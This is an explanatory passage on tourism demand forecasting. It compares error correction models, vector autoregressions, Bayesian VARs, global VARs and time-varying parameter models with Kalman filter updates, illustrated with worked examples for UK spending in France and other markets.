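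The Wickens–Breusch method estimates short-run and long-run effects in one step. As tourism researchers apply it, the change in demand depends on changes in the explanatory variables and on last period's levels of demand, income and prices. Dividing the coefficient on last period's income by the speed of adjustment gives the long-run income elasticity. Wickens and Breusch, in *Dynamic Specification, the Long Run and the Estimation of Transformed Regression Models*, showed how to obtain standard errors for these elasticities with standard methods. Banerjee, Galbraith and Dolado (1990), in *Dynamic Specification and Linear Transformations of the Autoregressive-Distributed Lag Model*, showed that different ways of rearranging an ADLM give numerically identical long-run elasticities. The elasticities differ only when researchers also drop terms or impose values.

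The estimates for France, worked out from the equations of Li, Wong and colleagues, differ considerably:

| Method | Income, same year | Income, long run | Own price, same year | Own price, long run | Gap closed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engle–Granger | 2.13 | 2.20 | −0.75 | −2.26 | 48% |
| Wickens–Breusch | 1.60 | 1.74 | −0.89 | −3.28 | 38% |
| Reduced ADLM | 1.04 | 1.81 | −1.15 | −3.14 | 58% |

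The two methods that include lags give fairly similar long-run estimates, and both give a lower income response and a higher price response than the static regression. This is consistent with a biased first step, though 33 observations are too few to confirm it. The Wickens–Breusch estimates are also uncertain because they are ratios whose denominator, the speed of adjustment, is estimated at 0.381 with a standard error of 0.148. If the speed of adjustment were one standard error higher or lower and nothing else changed, the long-run income elasticity would be 1.25 or 2.84. In practice, errors in the numerator and denominator partly offset each other.

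Søren Johansen's method uses maximum likelihood to estimate all the variables as a system, a kind of vector autoregression. Income and prices, as well as demand, may then respond to the gap. The method also tests how many long-run relationships there are, which can be up to three among four variables. For France, Li, Wong and colleagues found one, and in their Johansen equation 28% of the gap closes each year. Song and colleagues chose this method because earlier work by Song and Witt had judged its long-run coefficients more reliable and its forecasts more accurate. Li, Wong and colleagues saw no clear evidence that any of the methods is consistently superior. Stock and Watson, in *A simple estimator of cointegrating vectors in higher order integrated systems*, found that several good estimators performed well when the short-run behaviour was simple, but that their performance varied considerably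 when the simulated data resembled US money demand.

### A forecast for France

With the Engle–Granger estimates, the error correction equation for France is

Δln Qₜ = 2.130 Δln Yₜ − 0.750 Δln Pₜ − 0.372 Δln Sₜ − 0.076 ΔDₜ − 0.484 gapₜ₋₁

where the gap is actual ln Q minus the value from the static equation. The R-squared is 0.598, compared with 0.979 for the static equation, but the two figures are not comparable because changes are much harder to explain than levels that trend upwards. The ECM passes the tests of functional form and predictive failure that the static equation failed.

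Suppose that spending last year was 10% above its long-run level, and that income now grows by 2% with prices unchanged. Treating percentages as differences in logarithms, the forecast is

2.130 × 2 − 0.484 × 10 = 4.26 − 4.84 = −0.58

Spending falls by about 0.6% despite the rise in income. The long-run level rises by 2.200 × 2 = 4.4%, so the gap narrows from 10% to 10 − 0.6 − 4.4 = 5.0%. If income keeps growing by 2% a year, the forecasts for later years are as follows.

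| Year | Gap at start | Forecast growth | Gap at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | −0.6% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 3.7% | 0.4% |

A static regression would remove the whole gap at once and forecast a fall of 5.6% in the first year, while carrying the whole gap forward would give growth of 4.4%. The ECM forecast lies between these two, and how close it is to each depends on the speed of adjustment, which has a standard error of 0.160. The range within two standard errors of the estimate is 0.16 to 0.80. Half of a gap takes almost four years to close at the lower end of that range and less than six months at the upper end.

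In this equation, spending adjusts slowly mainly to prices. The response to income is nearly complete within the year, at 2.13 out of a long-run 2.20. A 1% rise in the relative price of France cuts real spending by 0.75% in the first year, 1.48% by the second, 1.86% by the third and 2.26% in the long run. A tour operator who judged a price rise by its first season would see only a third of its effect. The short-run coefficient on the price of substitutes has the opposite sign to the long-run one, but its standard error is 0.303, which makes it indistinguishable from zero.

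### Plans, habits and information

Engle and Granger trace one explanation for this behaviour to 1978 work on UK consumption by Davidson, Hendry, Srba and Yeo. When events frustrate consumers' plans, consumers adjust their plans for the next period to make up part of the difference. Error correction can also be the best response when information is incomplete or changing behaviour is costly.

A simple version of the adjustment-cost argument supposes that people choose q each year to minimise

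m(q − q\*)² + n(q − qₜ₋₁)²

where q\* is the spending they would choose if changing were free. The first term is the cost of being away from that level and the second is the cost of breaking a habit. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q − qₜ₋₁ = [m/(m + n)] × (q\* − qₜ₋₁)

so the speed of adjustment is m/(m + n). It is 0.484 if the two costs are nearly equal. This version also implies that the short-run elasticity is the long-run elasticity multiplied by the speed of adjustment. For the price of France that would be −2.258 × 0.484 = −1.09, about one standard error from the estimate of −0.75. For income it would be 1.06, only half the estimated 2.13 and more than two standard errors away. Habit may therefore help to explain the slow response to prices, but travellers seem to spend extra income on France almost immediately.

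The speed of adjustment alone can't distinguish between these explanations. If 48% of travellers completely reconsider their holiday each year and the rest repeat the last one, total spending adjusts in much the same way as if everyone closed 48% of their own gap. The equation also assumes that a gap of a given size closes at the same speed whether spending is too high or too low. And it keeps the long-run elasticities fixed, so the relationship between income and the spending that suits it never changes, though people may take years to reach that spending. The TVP-ECM, which lets the short-run response vary over time, relaxes only part of this assumption.

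### Does cointegration improve forecasts?

Early work suggested that imposing the long-run relationship between demand and income should improve forecasts, especially at long horizons. If the two series are cointegrated, forecasts that use the relationship eventually satisfy it exactly. The errors in forecasting each series keep growing with the horizon, but the error in forecasting the gap between them stays bounded. Engle and Yoo (1987), in *Forecasting and testing in co-integrated systems*, simulated cointegrated data and found that a model that imposed the relationship forecast better at long horizons than an unrestricted vector autoregression in levels.

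Christoffersen and Diebold (1998), in *Cointegration and Long-Horizon Forecasting*, disputed the explanation. Today's gap helps a forecast because it tends to close, but the gap expected far enough ahead is zero, whatever its size today. Knowing today's gap should therefore improve a forecast for next year far more than one for 20 years ahead.

In a simple case of theirs, income is a random walk and demand equals income plus a temporary gap, with shocks of equal variance to each. Measured in units of that variance, the mean squared error of a demand forecast h periods ahead is

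with cointegration: h + 1
from past demand alone: h + 1.62

Ignoring cointegration raises the mean squared forecast error by 31% one period ahead, 6% ten periods ahead and about 1% fifty periods ahead. The increase is 0.62 at every horizon, but the percentage falls because unpredictable income growth makes the total error larger at longer horizons.

Christoffersen and Diebold attributed the gain in Engle and Yoo's earlier simulations to treating the series as non-stationary. A vector autoregression in levels has to estimate how persistent the series are, and it tends to underestimate this in finite samples. Its forecasts therefore return towards an average that the true series do not have, and they get worse as the horizon lengthens. In 4,000 simulated samples of 100 observations, a vector autoregression in changes, which ignores cointegration but gets the persistence right, did as well at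 long horizons as the cointegrated model. Other simulations that Christoffersen and Diebold cite suggest that treating a system as slightly too non-stationary does little harm.

Their argument depends on the measure of accuracy. In the example, the mean squared error in forecasting the gap is 62% larger without cointegration, however far ahead the forecast. The larger error matters to an airport authority that forecasts both passenger numbers and hotel nights and needs the two to be consistent, but much less to a hotel that forecasts only its own bookings.

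The benefit of cointegration also depends on whether future income is known. Christoffersen and Diebold's forecasters had to predict income as well as demand. In an ex post test of the same example, the forecaster knows future income, and only the gap remains uncertain. At every horizon, the mean squared error is then 1 with cointegration and 2 for a regression in changes that starts from the latest level of demand. Ex post tests can therefore show a long-run benefit from cointegration that largely disappears when income must also be forecast.

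The evidence from real data is mixed. In *Assessing forecast performance in a cointegrated system* (1996), Hoffman and Rasche found improvements only in some cases, generally at longer horizons. Christoffersen and Diebold nevertheless cite the study in support of their own argument, because the gains were small. A later handbook chapter, *VARs, cointegration and common cycle restrictions*, used simulations and macroeconomic data to show that rules of thumb for when such restrictions help are hard to find.

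### Why an ADLM can forecast levels better

Li, Wong and colleagues found that the reduced ADLM forecast the level of spending more accurately overall than any of the three ECMs with fixed coefficients. They noted that Michael Clements and David Hendry had similarly found that equations in levels with no cointegration imposed do better at forecasting levels.

An ADLM and an ECM with the same terms are the same equation and give the same forecasts, so any difference in their forecasts must come from the restrictions. The Engle–Granger method fixes the long-run elasticities in the first step, and a mistake there causes larger forecast errors as the horizon lengthens. If the true income elasticity is 1.8 and the forecaster imposes 2.2, a 10% rise in income eventually makes the forecast about 4% too high. Estimating an ADLM instead sets the long-run elasticities to whatever values best fit the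 changes in demand.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of cointegration. The Wickens–Breusch equation for France imposes almost no restrictions beyond those of an ADLM, yet it ranked below the reduced ADLM. The main difference between them is that general-to-specific selection deleted two of the ADLM's nine coefficients. With at most 32 annual observations for estimation, having fewer coefficients may have helped more than working in levels. When the models forecast growth instead, the Engle–Granger ECM and the reduced ADLM were practically tied.

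### When the long-run level has moved

Error correction improves a forecast only if demand is returning to the level in the equation. Suppose a new low-cost airline route permanently raises the long-run level of spending in France by 15% (14 log points), while incomes and prices stay the same. Spending starts at its old long-run level and closes 48.4% of the gap to the new one each year, but the forecaster keeps using the old equation.

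| Year | Actual growth | ECM forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 3.5 | −3.3 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | −5.0 | 6.8 |

From the second year, the equation predicts a fall in spending while spending is rising, and the predicted fall grows as spending nears its new level. The error always equals the speed of adjustment multiplied by the shift, and starting each year's forecast from the latest data does not reduce it. A static regression would do even worse, with an error approaching the full 14.

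Hendry (2004), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models*, showed this happening to a model of UK demand for money. After legislation in 1984 allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts, people held much more money in them. The model still measured the cost of holding money by an outside interest rate, so it predicted a large fall in holdings during their largest sustained rise on record. Its 20 quarterly forecasts of growth in real money holdings had a root mean squared error of 4.9 percentage points. Clements and Hendry (1995), in *Forecasting in Cointegration Systems*, had earlier studied how cointegration affects forecast accuracy, also using UK money data as an illustration. Hendry later counted that study among the early work that had made ECMs look promising for forecasting, before they failed badly after structural breaks.

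His remedy was to subtract last period's ECM from this period's. With income and prices unchanged, the forecast becomes

Δqₜ = Δqₜ₋₁ − λΔqₜ₋₁

Differencing removes the long-run level from the model. In the French example, the forecast for the second year is then 6.8 − 0.484 × 6.8 = 3.5, which is exactly right, as is the forecast for the third. For UK money, differencing cut the error from 4.9 to 1.8 percentage points. A model that included the interest paid on current accounts had an error of only 1.1 points, and differencing that model raised its error to 1.8. Differencing therefore protects against a shift, but it discards useful information when no shift has occurred.

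Re-estimating the equation with recent data is a less satisfactory remedy. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008), in *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks*, found that as the UK sample grew to include the years after 1984, the estimated speed of adjustment fell from 0.10 to 0.05 per quarter. Forecasts tracked the data better, but only because the equation relied less on its long-run relationship. The level people were adjusting to had changed, so a forecaster who took the lower figure literally would wrongly conclude that they had become slower to adjust.

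## How does a vector autoregression forecast demand, income and prices together?

A vector autoregression (VAR) has one equation for each variable, and every equation contains past values of all the variables, so demand can depend on past income and income on past demand. The error correction forecast for France needed a figure for next year's UK income from another source, whereas a VAR forecasts income itself.

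### Two equations, iterated by hand

Feedback from demand to income is easiest to picture for holidays that people take in their own country, because their spending becomes other residents' income. Let dₜ be the percentage growth of this spending and gₜ the percentage growth of income. An invented VAR with one lag is

dₜ = 1 + 0.2dₜ₋₁ + 0.6gₜ₋₁ + e₁ₜ
gₜ = 1 + 0.1dₜ₋₁ + 0.4gₜ₋₁ + e₂ₜ

The shocks e₁ and e₂ are unpredictable, so the forecaster sets their future values to zero. Suppose that demand grew by 5% this year and income by 2%. The forecasts for next year are

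d = 1 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2
g = 1 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.3

For the year after, the forecaster puts these two forecasts back into the equations:

d = 1 + 0.2 × 3.2 + 0.6 × 2.3 = 3.02
g = 1 + 0.1 × 3.2 + 0.4 × 2.3 = 2.24

Further rounds bring the forecasts to rest at about 2.9% for demand and 2.1% for income.

The same arithmetic shows how a shock spreads over time, a path economists call an impulse response. If a craze for camping adds one percentage point to this year's demand growth, next year's demand growth is 0.2 points higher and income growth 0.1 points higher. In the following year, demand growth is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.10 points higher, and more than half of that comes through income. In the end, the level of demand is about 1.4% higher than without the craze. If income did not respond, it would be 1.25% higher.

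Neither equation contains the current value of the other variable. This can be a serious limitation, because UK spending in France seemed to respond to income almost entirely within the same year. In a VAR, such a link appears only as a correlation between the two shocks, which doesn't help a forecaster who doesn't yet know the year's income.

### Sims's objection to choosing the causes in advance

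Economists used to build systems of equations by deciding beforehand which variables caused which. They did so because a regression of quantity on price can mix the effect of price on travellers' demand with hotels' tendency to raise prices when they are busy. To separate the two, a researcher might assume that income affects demand but not supply, and that last year's price affects supply but not demand.

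In 1980 the economist Christopher Sims objected that researchers often made such assumptions only because they needed them to estimate the model. De Mello (2001), in *Theoretical and Empirical Issues in Tourism Demand Analysis*, quotes his complaint that large models contained "too many incredible restrictions". Sims proposed giving every variable its own equation and including the lags of all the variables in each one. Since only past values appear on the right-hand side, ordinary least squares can estimate each equation separately. Without those assumptions, however, the coefficients have no clear economic meaning. A VAR's coefficient on last year's price mixes travellers' response to the price with everything else that a high price last year tends to predict.

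Forecasting with a VAR doesn't require a separate model of income or prices, but the VAR's own income forecast may be poor. It uses only past values of the variables in the system, while a central bank's forecast can also take account of an announced tax rise. Tests of a VAR's demand forecasts normally include the effect of errors in its income forecast. An ex post test of an error correction model excludes such errors because it uses actual income, so comparing the two results favours the error correction model.

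A VAR is most convenient for long-range planning, because it forecasts income and prices along with demand. In *Forecasting Tourism-Generated Employment*, Witt, Song and Wanhill (2004) forecast how many jobs foreign visitors would support in Denmark up to 2010. Their data ran from 1969 to 1999, so a single-equation model would first have needed 11 years of income and price forecasts. They instead used an unrestricted VAR, which keeps every lag of every variable, after a forecasting competition between models showed that it was likely to forecast visitors' spending most accurately. They then fed its forecasts into an input–output model, which traces how spending in one industry creates work in others. The resulting forecasts showed the largest job gains in shops, hotels and restaurants.

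Other results for Denmark were less favourable to the VAR. Wong, Song and Chon (2006), in *Bayesian Models for Tourism Demand Forecasting*, report that an earlier comparison by Song, Witt and Jensen found no-change forecasts more accurate than a VAR at short and medium horizons. That comparison used data for 1969 to 1997, nearly the same years as the more favourable Danish study.

### Is there any feedback to capture?

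De Mello studied how UK residents divided their tourism spending among France, Spain and Portugal from 1969 to 1997. Her basic VAR has six variables: the budget shares of France and Spain, the price levels of all three countries, and real spending per head. Portugal's share is the remainder.

Her estimates show little sign of feedback. In the equation for spending per head, last year's shares and prices were jointly insignificant, and nearly all the explanatory power came from last year's spending. In the three price equations, none of the six coefficients on last year's shares had a t-ratio above 1.6. The French and Spanish shares move in nearly opposite directions, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate, so the shares could still have a joint effect despite the low t-ratios. But on this evidence, British tourists' choice among the three countries had no clear influence on prices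 there. For a market like this, a VAR's main advantage over a single equation may be convenience.

### Counting coefficients and choosing lags

With m variables, p lags and an intercept in each equation, a VAR has m + pm² coefficients. The table applies this formula to demand, income, the destination's price and the price of substitutes, with 30 years of annual data.

| Lags | Coefficients in the system | Coefficients per equation | Usable observations | Observations per coefficient |
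|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 29 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 36 | 9 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 68 | 17 | 26 | 1.5 |

Many annual tourism samples have only 25 to 35 observations. Quarterly samples are longer, averaging 76 quarters in the studies that Li, Song and Witt reviewed, but a quarterly model often needs at least four lags and seasonal dummies. Adding a fifth variable to a model with two lags would also raise the total number of coefficients from 36 to 55.

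Imprecise coefficients harm forecasts more in a VAR because the forecaster applies them again at each step. Suppose a variable keeps 90% of any departure from its average from one year to the next, but the estimate is 105%. After five years, the true departure has shrunk to 59% of its original size, while the forecast departure has grown to 128%. Wong and colleagues note that VARs with too many coefficients often show this kind of explosive behaviour.

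Too few lags cause a different problem. If demand responds to prices after two years and the model has one lag, the missing response ends up in the errors. Successive errors are then correlated, and the estimates can be biased even in large samples. Researchers usually choose the number of lags with an information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each extra coefficient. Two common ones, both of which the researcher tries to make as small as possible, are

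Akaike: ln|Σ| + 2k/T
Schwarz: ln|Σ| + k ln(T)/T

where |Σ| measures the overall size of the errors, k is the number of coefficients and T is the number of observations. Going from one lag to two in a four-variable VAR adds 16 coefficients. With 28 observations, the Akaike criterion accepts the second lag only if it cuts the error variance of each equation by about 25%, assuming equal cuts in all four. The Schwarz criterion requires about 38%.

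In de Mello's six-variable system, where a second lag adds 36 coefficients, two lags scored marginally better on the Akaike criterion, but one lag scored clearly better on the Schwarz criterion. She used one lag because a likelihood ratio test did not show that the second improved the fit by more than chance would. Wong and colleagues, with 28 years of data, started from four lags, tested successively fewer and settled on two.

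Advocates of VARs, including Sims, advise against deleting individual lags that look insignificant, because the lags are so highly correlated with one another that their separate t-ratios are poor guides. The general-to-specific selection that produced the reduced equation for France takes the opposite approach.

### The cointegrated VAR

The two-equation example used growth rates, which discards any long-run relationship between the levels of demand and income. A VAR in levels keeps the relationship but doesn't impose it. The cointegrated VAR, or vector error correction model, imposes it on the whole system. With two lags in levels, it is

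Δzₜ = c + αβ′zₜ₋₁ + ΓΔzₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where z is the list of variables. The product β′z is the gap from the long-run relationship, and α contains a separate speed of adjustment for each variable. Γ contains the effects of last period's changes.

Suppose that the gap is q − 2y, where q and y are the logarithms of demand and income, and that demand is 10% above its long-run level. Suppose also that demand falls by 0.4 times the gap, or 4%, and income rises by 0.05 times the gap, or 0.5%. The long-run level of demand, 2y, then rises by 1%, and the gap shrinks to 10 − 4 − 1 = 5%. A single demand equation with the same speed of adjustment would leave a gap of 6%, because income would not respond.

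Imposing cointegration also reduces the number of coefficients to estimate. In an unrestricted VAR with four variables, the effects of last period's levels take up 16 coefficients. If there is one long-run relationship, they take up only seven: four speeds of adjustment and three long-run coefficients. In a model with two lags, this reduces the total from 36 to 27.

Johansen's method has two tests for the number of long-run relationships, and they often disagree. De Mello had reason to expect two relationships, because three shares that add up to one leave two independent share equations. For her basic VAR, both tests agreed. A second version treated spending per head as determined outside the system and included dummy variables for political and economic events. For that version, one test indicated two relationships and the other only one, and she kept two.

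She then added restrictions from consumer theory, including that an equal rise in all prices and in the budget leaves the shares unchanged. She also assumed that French prices do not affect Portugal's share and that Portuguese prices do not affect France's. Her tests did not reject these restrictions. To compare forecasts, she estimated every version on data up to 1993 and forecast the shares for 1994 to 1997. The table gives the root mean squared errors in percentage points.

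| Version | France | Spain | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic VAR | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Basic VAR, cointegrated | 6.2 | 6.4 | 0.3 |
| Basic VAR, cointegrated, with theory | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| VAR with dummies | 4.3 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| VAR with dummies, cointegrated | 2.0 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| VAR with dummies, cointegrated, with theory | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Adding cointegration alone doubled the basic VAR's errors for France and Spain. The large improvement came only when de Mello combined cointegration with the dummies and the restrictions from theory. Sims had wanted to avoid such prior assumptions, but de Mello's followed from a general theory of consumer choice and from knowledge of the three countries, and she could test them.

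The test was easy in some respects. France's actual share stayed between 38.5% and 40.5% throughout, so a forecaster who repeated the 1994 figure would have been wrong by at most 1.2 percentage points in the next three years. De Mello had also used the data up to 1997 to develop the models and test the restrictions, so the forecast years were not entirely new to her.

She also compared the VARs with static and dynamic almost ideal demand systems, which are sets of equations that explain each destination's share of the budget by all the destinations' prices and total real spending. The VAR with dummies and theoretical restrictions forecast best for France and Spain, and the dynamic demand system forecast best for Portugal. De Mello and Nell later published *The forecasting ability of a cointegrated VAR system* (2005).

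### Shrinking the coefficients towards a random walk

Bayesian estimation is a less drastic way to control the number of coefficients than deleting lags. The researcher specifies beforehand which values are plausible and how much confidence to place in them. The data then move the estimates away from these values, and stronger evidence moves them further.

The usual starting point is the Minnesota prior, which Robert Litterman introduced in 1979. It supposes that each variable follows its own random walk, possibly with a steady drift. The expected coefficient on a variable's own first lag is therefore one, and every other lag has an expected coefficient of zero. In the version that Wong and colleagues used, the prior variance of the coefficient on lag p of variable i, in the equation for variable j, is

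vⱼᵢₚ = [γ × f(j,i) / pᵈ]² × (sⱼ / sᵢ)²

A smaller prior variance holds the coefficient closer to its expected value. The overall tightness γ applies to every lag, and the decay d makes the prior tighter for more distant lags. The factor f(j,i) equals one for a variable's own lags and makes the prior tighter for lags of other variables. The ratio sⱼ/sᵢ adjusts for scale, where each s is the typical error in forecasting a variable from its own past.

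Suppose γ = 0.1, d = 1 and f = 0.5, and the typical error is 10% for tourist arrivals and 2% for income. In the arrivals equation, the prior standard deviation is 0.1 for the coefficient on last year's arrivals and 0.05 for the coefficient on arrivals two years ago. For the coefficient on last year's income, it is 0.1 × 0.5 × 10/2 = 0.25.

For a single coefficient, the Bayesian estimate is an average of the prior value and the least squares estimate, each weighted by one over its variance. If least squares gives a coefficient of 1.0 on last year's income with a standard error of 0.5, the result is

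(1.0/0.5² + 0/0.25²) / (1/0.5² + 1/0.25²) = 4/20 = 0.2

If a longer sample gave a standard error of 0.1, the estimate would be 0.86, so the prior matters most in short samples. The prior can also be wrong: a coefficient of 2 on last year's income is eight standard deviations from the value expected here, although income elasticities of about that size are common in tourism.

Wong and colleagues tested this approach on annual arrivals in Hong Kong from six countries. They estimated the models on data for 1973 to 1996 and forecast one to three years ahead. Their standard Bayesian VAR used the settings above. In a "univariate" version, they reduced f to 0.01, which almost removes the influence of income and prices. The table gives Theil's U, the root mean squared error divided by that of a no-change forecast, averaged over the three horizons. A value below one means the model was more accurate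 than the no-change forecast.

| Origin | Unrestricted VAR | Standard Bayesian VAR | Univariate Bayesian model | Ordinary autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2.28 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Canada | 1.20 | 1.07 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| France | 3.99 | 1.74 | 1.21 | 0.96 |
| Germany | 1.49 | 1.40 | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| UK | 2.27 | 1.08 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| USA | 2.22 | 1.08 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Shrinkage greatly improved the VAR, though not on every measure. For Canada, the unrestricted VAR had a smaller mean absolute error than the standard Bayesian version. The standard version was also less accurate than the no-change forecast for all six countries. The univariate model did best overall, but its arrivals depend almost entirely on their own past, so it barely uses the links between variables that a VAR is built to capture. Most of the benefit of shrinkage therefore seems to come from suppressing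 those links.

Wong and colleagues also tried choosing a separate f for each pair of variables to minimise the errors in the test period. Even with this advantage, the model did little better than the standard version. They suggest that past income and prices did not help because tourists respond to changes in both within the same year. The evidence covers at most six test years, starting with the Asian financial crisis of 1997, which made travel to Hong Kong hard for any model to forecast.

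### Global VARs

An unrestricted VAR for many countries has too many coefficients to estimate reliably in the ordinary way. Cao (2022), in *Vector Autoregressive Models*, examined earnings from foreign tourists, GDP and prices in 24 countries. With these 72 variables and one lag, an unrestricted VAR has 73 coefficients in each equation, or 5,256 in total, to estimate from 80 quarters of data.

A global VAR replaces the many foreign variables with weighted averages. If half of a country's trade is with China, 30% with Japan and 20% with Malaysia, and their economies grow by 4%, 1% and 5%, foreign growth is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.3%. The researcher first estimates a small VAR for each country that includes the current and past foreign averages. An equation with one lag has only ten coefficients: an intercept, three on the country's own variables and six on the foreign ones. The researcher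 then combines the country models into a single system, in which a recession in China can reduce tourism in Thailand both directly and through other countries. The method assumes that no country has a lasting influence on its own foreign averages, which is more plausible for Thailand than for the United States.

Cao forecast Thailand's real tourism earnings for 2017 to 2019. The errors below are MAPEs, in per cent.

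| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.2 | 5.1 | 10.9 |
| VAR | 3.0 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Global VAR | 2.9 | 9.8 | 22.4 |
| Bayesian VAR | 2.0 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Bayesian global VAR | 2.5 | 4.1 | 11.3 |

The global VAR was the least accurate at the two longer horizons, even though Cao gave it the actual later values of the foreign variables. Shrinkage again made a large difference, and the Bayesian global VAR was the most accurate model four quarters ahead. However, its error was smaller at four quarters than at three, which suggests some luck in a test on one country over three years.

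Studies of other markets give mixed results. Cao reports that Gunter and Zekan (2021) found a global VAR less accurate than both an ordinary VAR and a naive forecast at predicting air passenger numbers, especially more than three quarters ahead. *Modeling and forecasting regional tourism demand* (Assaf, Li and colleagues, 2019) used a Bayesian global VAR with a different prior, and Cao reports that it clearly outperformed other VARs. That is weak evidence that the model forecasts well, because many VARs are less accurate than a no-change forecast.

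### Feedback with fixed coefficients

An ordinary VAR has fixed coefficients, so it captures feedback among demand, income and prices but not changing tastes. Its impulse responses are the same for a shock in 1975 as for one in 2005, although they can seem to show changing tastes because demand responds by different amounts one, two and three years after a shock.

In the two-equation example, suppose that people become less keen on domestic holidays, and the effect of last year's income growth falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Without new shocks, demand grows by 2.6% next year and 2.2% the year after. A forecaster using the old coefficients still expects 3.2% and 3.0%. The error grows partly because the second forecast builds on the first, which was already too high.

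De Mello's dummies allowed for some change at known dates. One covers the years from 1989, after Spain and Portugal had joined the European Community, and adds about four percentage points to France's long-run share in her fully restricted model. It shifts the share but not the response to prices, and a forecaster can add such a dummy only after the change has shown up in the data. VARs with changing coefficients can adjust without a dummy for each event, but they require estimating even more parameters from the same short samples.

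## How does a time-varying parameter model track changing elasticities?

A time-varying parameter (TVP) model revises the coefficients of the demand equation a little with each new observation. But with four coefficients and 30 years of annual data, it has to estimate 120 coefficient values from only 30 observations. Sarris (1973), in *A Bayesian Approach to Estimation of Time-Varying Regression Coefficients*, noted that estimating such changes requires restricting the forms they may take.

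### The state space form

The usual restriction is that each coefficient follows a random walk. With income growth as the only explanatory variable, the model has two equations:

dₜ = βₜgₜ + εₜ
βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + ωₜ

Here d and g are the percentage growth of demand and income, as in the VAR example. The first equation is the observation equation, in which βₜ is the income elasticity in year t. The second is the state equation, which describes how this elasticity changes from year to year. Together they are called a state space form, which economists borrowed from control engineering.

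A rainy summer might lower demand for one year through ε without changing the elasticity. A shock to ω changes the elasticity, which then stays at its new value until another shock to ω. Let h be the variance of ε, the observation noise, and w the variance of ω, the coefficient noise. If w is zero, the elasticity never changes and the model is an ordinary regression.

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) lists simplicity among the reasons the random walk is popular, since only one new parameter, w, governs the whole path of a coefficient. The random walk also suits a forecaster who has no particular reason to expect the elasticity to rise or fall.

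### One update by hand

The Kalman filter estimates the elasticity one year at a time. Suppose last year's estimate was 2.0 with a variance of 0.04, the coefficient noise is 0.01 and the observation noise is 0.05. Income now grows by 1% and demand by 1.6%.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the elasticity | same as last year | 2.0 |
| Add the coefficient noise to its variance, V | 0.04 + 0.01 | 0.05 |
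| Forecast demand growth | 2.0 × 1 | 2.0 |
| Compare with actual growth | 1.6 − 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Find the variance of the forecast error, F = g²V + h | 1² × 0.05 + 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Compute the gain, K = gV/F | 1 × 0.05/0.10 | 0.5 |
| Update the elasticity | 2.0 + 0.5 × (−0.4) | 1.8 |
| Update its variance, (1 − Kg)V | (1 − 0.5 × 1) × 0.05 | 0.025 |

The gain is 0.5 because uncertainty about the elasticity adds as much to the variance of the forecast error as ordinary noise does. The update therefore attributes half of the error to a wrong elasticity estimate and half to noise.

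The variance falls to 0.025 whatever the size of the error. An error of −4 would move the elasticity ten times as far but leave the same variance, so the variance cannot be used to detect that the model has gone wrong.

In the following year the variance rises to 0.035 before the update, and the gain is 0.035/0.085 = 0.41. If income keeps growing by 1% a year, the gain settles at 0.36. The latest year then has a weight of 36% in the estimate, the year before it 23% and the year before that 15%. In an ordinary regression, where w is zero, the gain would shrink to about 0.03 by the thirtieth year and continue to fall.

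The size of an update also depends on how much income changed. Suppose the observation noise has a more realistic standard deviation of three percentage points, so that h is 9, and V is again 0.05. If income grows by 2% and demand growth is four points below the forecast, the estimated elasticity falls by only 0.04. If income had grown by 6%, the same error would lower it by 0.11. If income had not changed, the gain would be zero and the estimate would stay the same, so an estimated elasticity can stay flat for years because income has not changed.

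With several explanatory variables, the model uses one forecast error to revise all the coefficients at once. Suppose the income and price coefficients are equally uncertain and their errors are unrelated. If income has risen by 3% and the relative price by 1%, the update moves the income coefficient three times as far as the price coefficient, even if only travellers' response to prices has changed. Later forecast errors may correct the mistake, provided income and prices don't keep moving together.

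The filter also needs starting values for the coefficients. A forecaster with no prior information can use a "diffuse" start, which gives the first coefficients a very large variance, so the first few observations determine them almost entirely. Li and colleagues started their model of UK spending in France this way, so their plotted coefficients begin in 1978, although the data begin in 1972.

### Estimating the noise variances

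The worked example took h and w as given, but in practice the forecaster has to estimate them. The usual method is maximum likelihood. For any trial values of h and w, the filter produces a forecast error v and an error variance F for every year, and the log-likelihood is

−½ Σ [ln(2πFₜ) + vₜ²/Fₜ]

A computer tries different variances until it finds the pair that makes this sum as large as possible. The second term lowers the sum when the variances are too low, because large errors then look almost impossible, and the first term lowers it when they are too high.

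We can separate h from w by the pattern of the errors, but not by their size alone. When the elasticity has fallen and income is growing, demand tends to be below the forecast for several years in a row. Ordinary noise doesn't produce such runs. But thirty annual observations contain few runs from which to estimate the five variances in an equation with four changing coefficients.

The estimate of w is often exactly zero. Estima's *Stock Watson JASA 1998*, a guide from an econometric software firm, explains that the likelihood can peak at a negative variance. Since a variance can't be negative, the estimate stops at zero, and the model becomes a regression with fixed coefficients even though the true coefficient drifts.

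Stock and Watson, in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (1998), calculated how often this happens when the only changing coefficient is the average level of a series. The probabilities depend on the sample length multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations, √w/√h. The table converts their results to a sample of 30 observations, and its figures are approximate because the results come from large-sample theory. The first version of maximum likelihood estimates the coefficient's unknown starting value as a fixed number, while the second treats it as random, as a diffuse start does.

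| True √w/√h | Estimate is zero, fixed start | Estimate is zero, random start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 66% |
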